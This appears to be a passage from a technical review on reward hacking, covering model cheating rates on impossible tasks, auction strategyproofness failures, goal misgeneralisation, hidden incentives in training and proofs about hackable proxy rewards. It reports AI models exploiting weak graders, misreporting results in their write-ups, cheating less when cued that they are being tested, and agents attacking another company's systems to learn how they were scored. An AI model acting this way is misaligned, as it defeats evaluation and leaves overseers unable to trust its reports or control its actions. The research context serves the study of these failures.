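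Newer models also hack less in several tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for tasks with no honest solution:

| Task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
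| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. Such comparisons show progress but don't show what caused it, because new models differ from old ones in much more than the penalties used to train them.

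A lower rate in tests may also overstate the improvement outside them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of tasks that invite cheating, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In one environment, however, adding a line that said the benchmark measured agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

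Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task, and some descriptions of its solutions gave numbers that differed from those in its code. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that the model misreports results and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, much of the threefold improvement is specific to tasks that are recognisable as tests.

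## What can a proof about the objective fail to cover?

A proof that participants can't gain by lying depends on assumptions about who they are, what they can do and what they want, although it doesn't depend on a search or a monitor. A proof about a training reward also doesn't establish whether training will find the behaviour the reward favours.

### One bidder, two names

Strategyproofness covers a single participant who enters once and misreports its value. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction has this property. VCG is the affine maximizer with equal weights and no boosts, so each winner pays the value the others lose because of that winner.

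Suppose Anna values a pair of vases at 6. Ben values the pair at 5 and a single vase at nothing. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, use these values to show how Anna can save money by entering twice and bidding for one vase under each name:

| Anna's entry | Total payment | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| One name, 6 for the pair | 5 | 1 |
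| Two names, each bidding 4 for one vase | 2 | 4 |
| Two names, each bidding 5 for one vase | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, if either name left the auction, Ben would win and gain 5, while the other name would lose a vase it claims to value at 4. Each name therefore pays 1. In the third row, the same calculation gives a payment of 0.

Two real bidders can do the same by colluding. Suppose Carla and Dev each want a different vase and value it at 2. If both are honest, Ben wins. If both bid 5, they win and pay nothing. Neither gains by lying alone, because whoever lied would pay 3 for a vase they value at 2. Strategyproofness doesn't rule out this collusion, because each false bid helps the other bidder.

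Lehmann and colleagues prove that a bidder can't gain by using false names in VCG if the other bidders' combined values are *submodular*, meaning that an extra item is worth less to them the more they already have. Ben's values don't meet this condition because one vase is worth nothing to him until he has a second. Additive bidders do meet it, but the theorem covers VCG, not the learned auctions described above.

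A seller can instead require an auction in which bidders never gain by using false names. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, such an auction can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best total value for m items, or about 18% for ten. The auction may still not protect against a bidder who withdraws some of the false names after seeing the result. Preventing that requires a stronger property, according to *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012).

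Collusion is harder to exclude. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) describes rules that can make collusion unprofitable for losing bidders like Carla and Dev, but notes that no mechanism is immune to collusion by every group. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion in VCG greatly reduces the total value to bidders only when the coalition is large. The seller can still lose a lot. If Ben agrees to bid 0 for the painting that Anna values at 8, she still gets it but pays nothing instead of 5.

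Sellers can check identities and forbid agreements, but the guarantee then depends on enforcement as well as on the auction's form. AI agents can have many more possible actions than bidders do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked another company's systems, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

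### Optimal behaviour and trained behaviour

A guarantee about a reward applies only to a system that optimises the reward perfectly. Training may fall short of that, as it did when Qwen3-8B stayed poorly calibrated under Damani and colleagues' reward. RochetNet's guarantee, by contrast, holds however badly its training goes.

A trained system can also pursue the wrong goal competently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the example of a game-playing agent that received a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was usually at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there rather than to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the first experiments to show this failure, which it calls *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add examples from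 several kinds of deep-learning system and stress that the failure can happen even when the specification is correct.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training to nearly the best average reward may not prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of at most 1 per maze for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner falls short of the best average reward by at most 0.001. Training that gets within 0.001 of the optimum could therefore produce this mouse, which would fail in most mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

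The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the experiments. In two of three maze tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough.

They propose training against an adversary that selects the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. They call this shortfall "regret", but it has nothing to do with misreporting. If training brings the worst-case shortfall within ε of the minimum, the agent loses at most ε on average, whatever mix of mazes it meets later. When 1% of the mazes were distinguishing ones, every version of this method produced an agent that learned the right goal in the cheese-in-the-corner task.

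Like RegretNet's penalty, this method depends on finding the bad cases. In a task with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best possible reward did worse than ordinary training. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can reach every relevant maze and that the reward is correct in each one.

### An incentive that returns during training

Rewarding an agent one step at a time, as MONA does, removes the direct incentive to invest in later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that another part of the training procedure can bring it back. Their test is a repeated game that an agent plays against its own previous action:

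| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current step. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, and with a basic learning algorithm it almost always did.

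Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common method for tuning learning rates. It trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Agents that had cooperated earlier had higher rewards when the procedure compared them, so it tended to copy them. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the instruction to ignore future rewards had not changed.

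Even without an outer loop, an agent can learn to cooperate when its objective gives no weight to future rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, and in three of five runs the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly sees cooperation followed by cooperation, which earns 0, and defection followed by defection, which earns −0.5. It can therefore credit its current cooperation with a reward that its previous cooperation earned.

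The same problem could arise with MONA if developers trained several versions of a model and kept the one with the highest reward over whole episodes. This selection would favour multi-step strategies that MONA's objective doesn't reward.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation goes to another. This reduced cooperation to near the normal level in most tests, but it stayed as high as 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every step. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more.

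Later work shows that earlier stages of training matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, then trained 96 of them on a new target. When these agents were given a choice between two objects, preferences for the colour or shape of the first target persisted, even when the second target had neither. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. A proof about the second stage's reward would therefore not establish what such an agent does when it has a choice it didn't have in training.

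Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences from the agents' training history with a simple model, so developers may eventually anticipate such effects. But their mazes are far simpler than the settings in which language models work.

Good behaviour learned in an earlier stage of training may also fail to last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained the language model gpt-oss-20b on rewards that it could hack, and its hacking rate on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first gone through *character training*, which teaches a model to follow a written set of values, still learned to hack in coding tasks. But on text tasks unlike those in the later training, they hacked about half as often as the model without character training.

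### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Developers usually can't write down everything they want, so they train on a *proxy* reward. Ideally, raising the proxy reward would never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this is almost never possible if the agent may choose its actions at random.

Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

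J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. A reward function is *trivial* if every policy in the set earns the same under it. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the same order.

The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable relative to each other over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, then they are equivalent. A useful proxy therefore has to rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

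An example from Skalse and colleagues shows why randomness matters. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot decides whether to clean each room without randomness, the two rewards are unhackable, because leaving out one room can keep the proxy from registering an improvement but can't reverse a ranking.

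Now let the robot choose at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy scores the first two policies equally. Lowering the second policy's chance of cleaning the attic produces the third policy, which the proxy scores below the first even though the third has a higher true reward.

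The general argument is similar. If two reward functions are unhackable but not equivalent, one of them must rate some pair of policies equally while the other prefers one of the pair. With stochastic policies, a small change in the probabilities can break that tie in the wrong direction. Such a change always exists because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state:

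J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later times counting less if the agent discounts future rewards. Unless a linear function is constant, it rises in some direction from every point inside the set, so it has no flat regions where a tie would be safe.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction.

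Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so that set doesn't include them.

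*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward. Even a guarantee this small can be useful, because if the best policy scores higher than the reference under the corrected reward, it is no worse than the reference under the true reward. But training may stop at a third policy, which the result doesn't cover.

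*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of "unhackable" is too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also call it arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of a single pair of policies, even if training would never reach either one. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this matters little because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve it.

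The theorem also doesn't rule out narrower guarantees. Decoupled approval, for example, can remove the reward for one kind of tampering without ranking every policy correctly.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise a proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems that generate several answers and choose among them by a proxy score. Generating more answers can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. A well-chosen limit on selection kept the early gain and avoided most of the later loss. But in some cases the true reward fell from the start, so no amount of selection helped.

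Even with a correct reward, an agent that plans ahead can rank policies wrongly if its model of the world is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a wrong model almost always reverses the ranking of at least two policies in a large set. Limiting the agent to finitely many policies guarantees that a safe but imperfect reward exists, but doesn't guarantee the same for world models. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size. These results matter for defences against tampering that evaluate predicted futures, such as current-function scoring.

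### A correct proof of the wrong property

The auction proofs assume that bidders don't care who gets the other items, as Lehmann and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose that Anna values a painting at 8 but would lose 3 if Ben got it, and that Ben bids 10 in a second-price auction. If Anna bids 8, Ben wins and her utility is −3. If she bids 10.50, she wins, pays 10 and her utility is −2. She does better by bidding above her value, which doesn't contradict the proof because the proof covers only bidders who don't care who gets the painting if they lose.

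In this case the designer could let Anna report her loss as well and charge her accordingly. But someone has to notice that the loss exists, and they can't learn that from the proof.

AI training rewards can go wrong in the same way. *SimHack* (2026) studies programming tasks with a deliberate loophole. The reward is

0.5 × (the code compiles) + 3 × (the code passes the real tests or a weaker check)

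where each statement in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. In one version, the model can write the function that performs the weaker check. A program that solves the problem earns 3.5, and so does a useless program that comes with a test it is sure to pass. A proof that training maximises this reward would be no evidence that the model solves the problems.

The error in this formula is easy to see because the designers put it there. An error can also be a simple omission. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts with a reward that checked only the answer's format. The reward rose to 4.7 times its initial level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Rewards that took the answer into account produced over four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

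Even a correct measure of success may not specify which methods are acceptable. Krueger and colleagues' recommender could improve its accuracy by learning what users like or by changing users until they were easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies the goal, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means.

Independent tests can expose some of these errors. *SimHack* runs each program against the real tests and separately labels attempts to use the loophole, so it can distinguish hacks from honest solutions that earn the same reward. A program that tries to exploit the loophole counts as a hack even if its solution works and passes the real tests.
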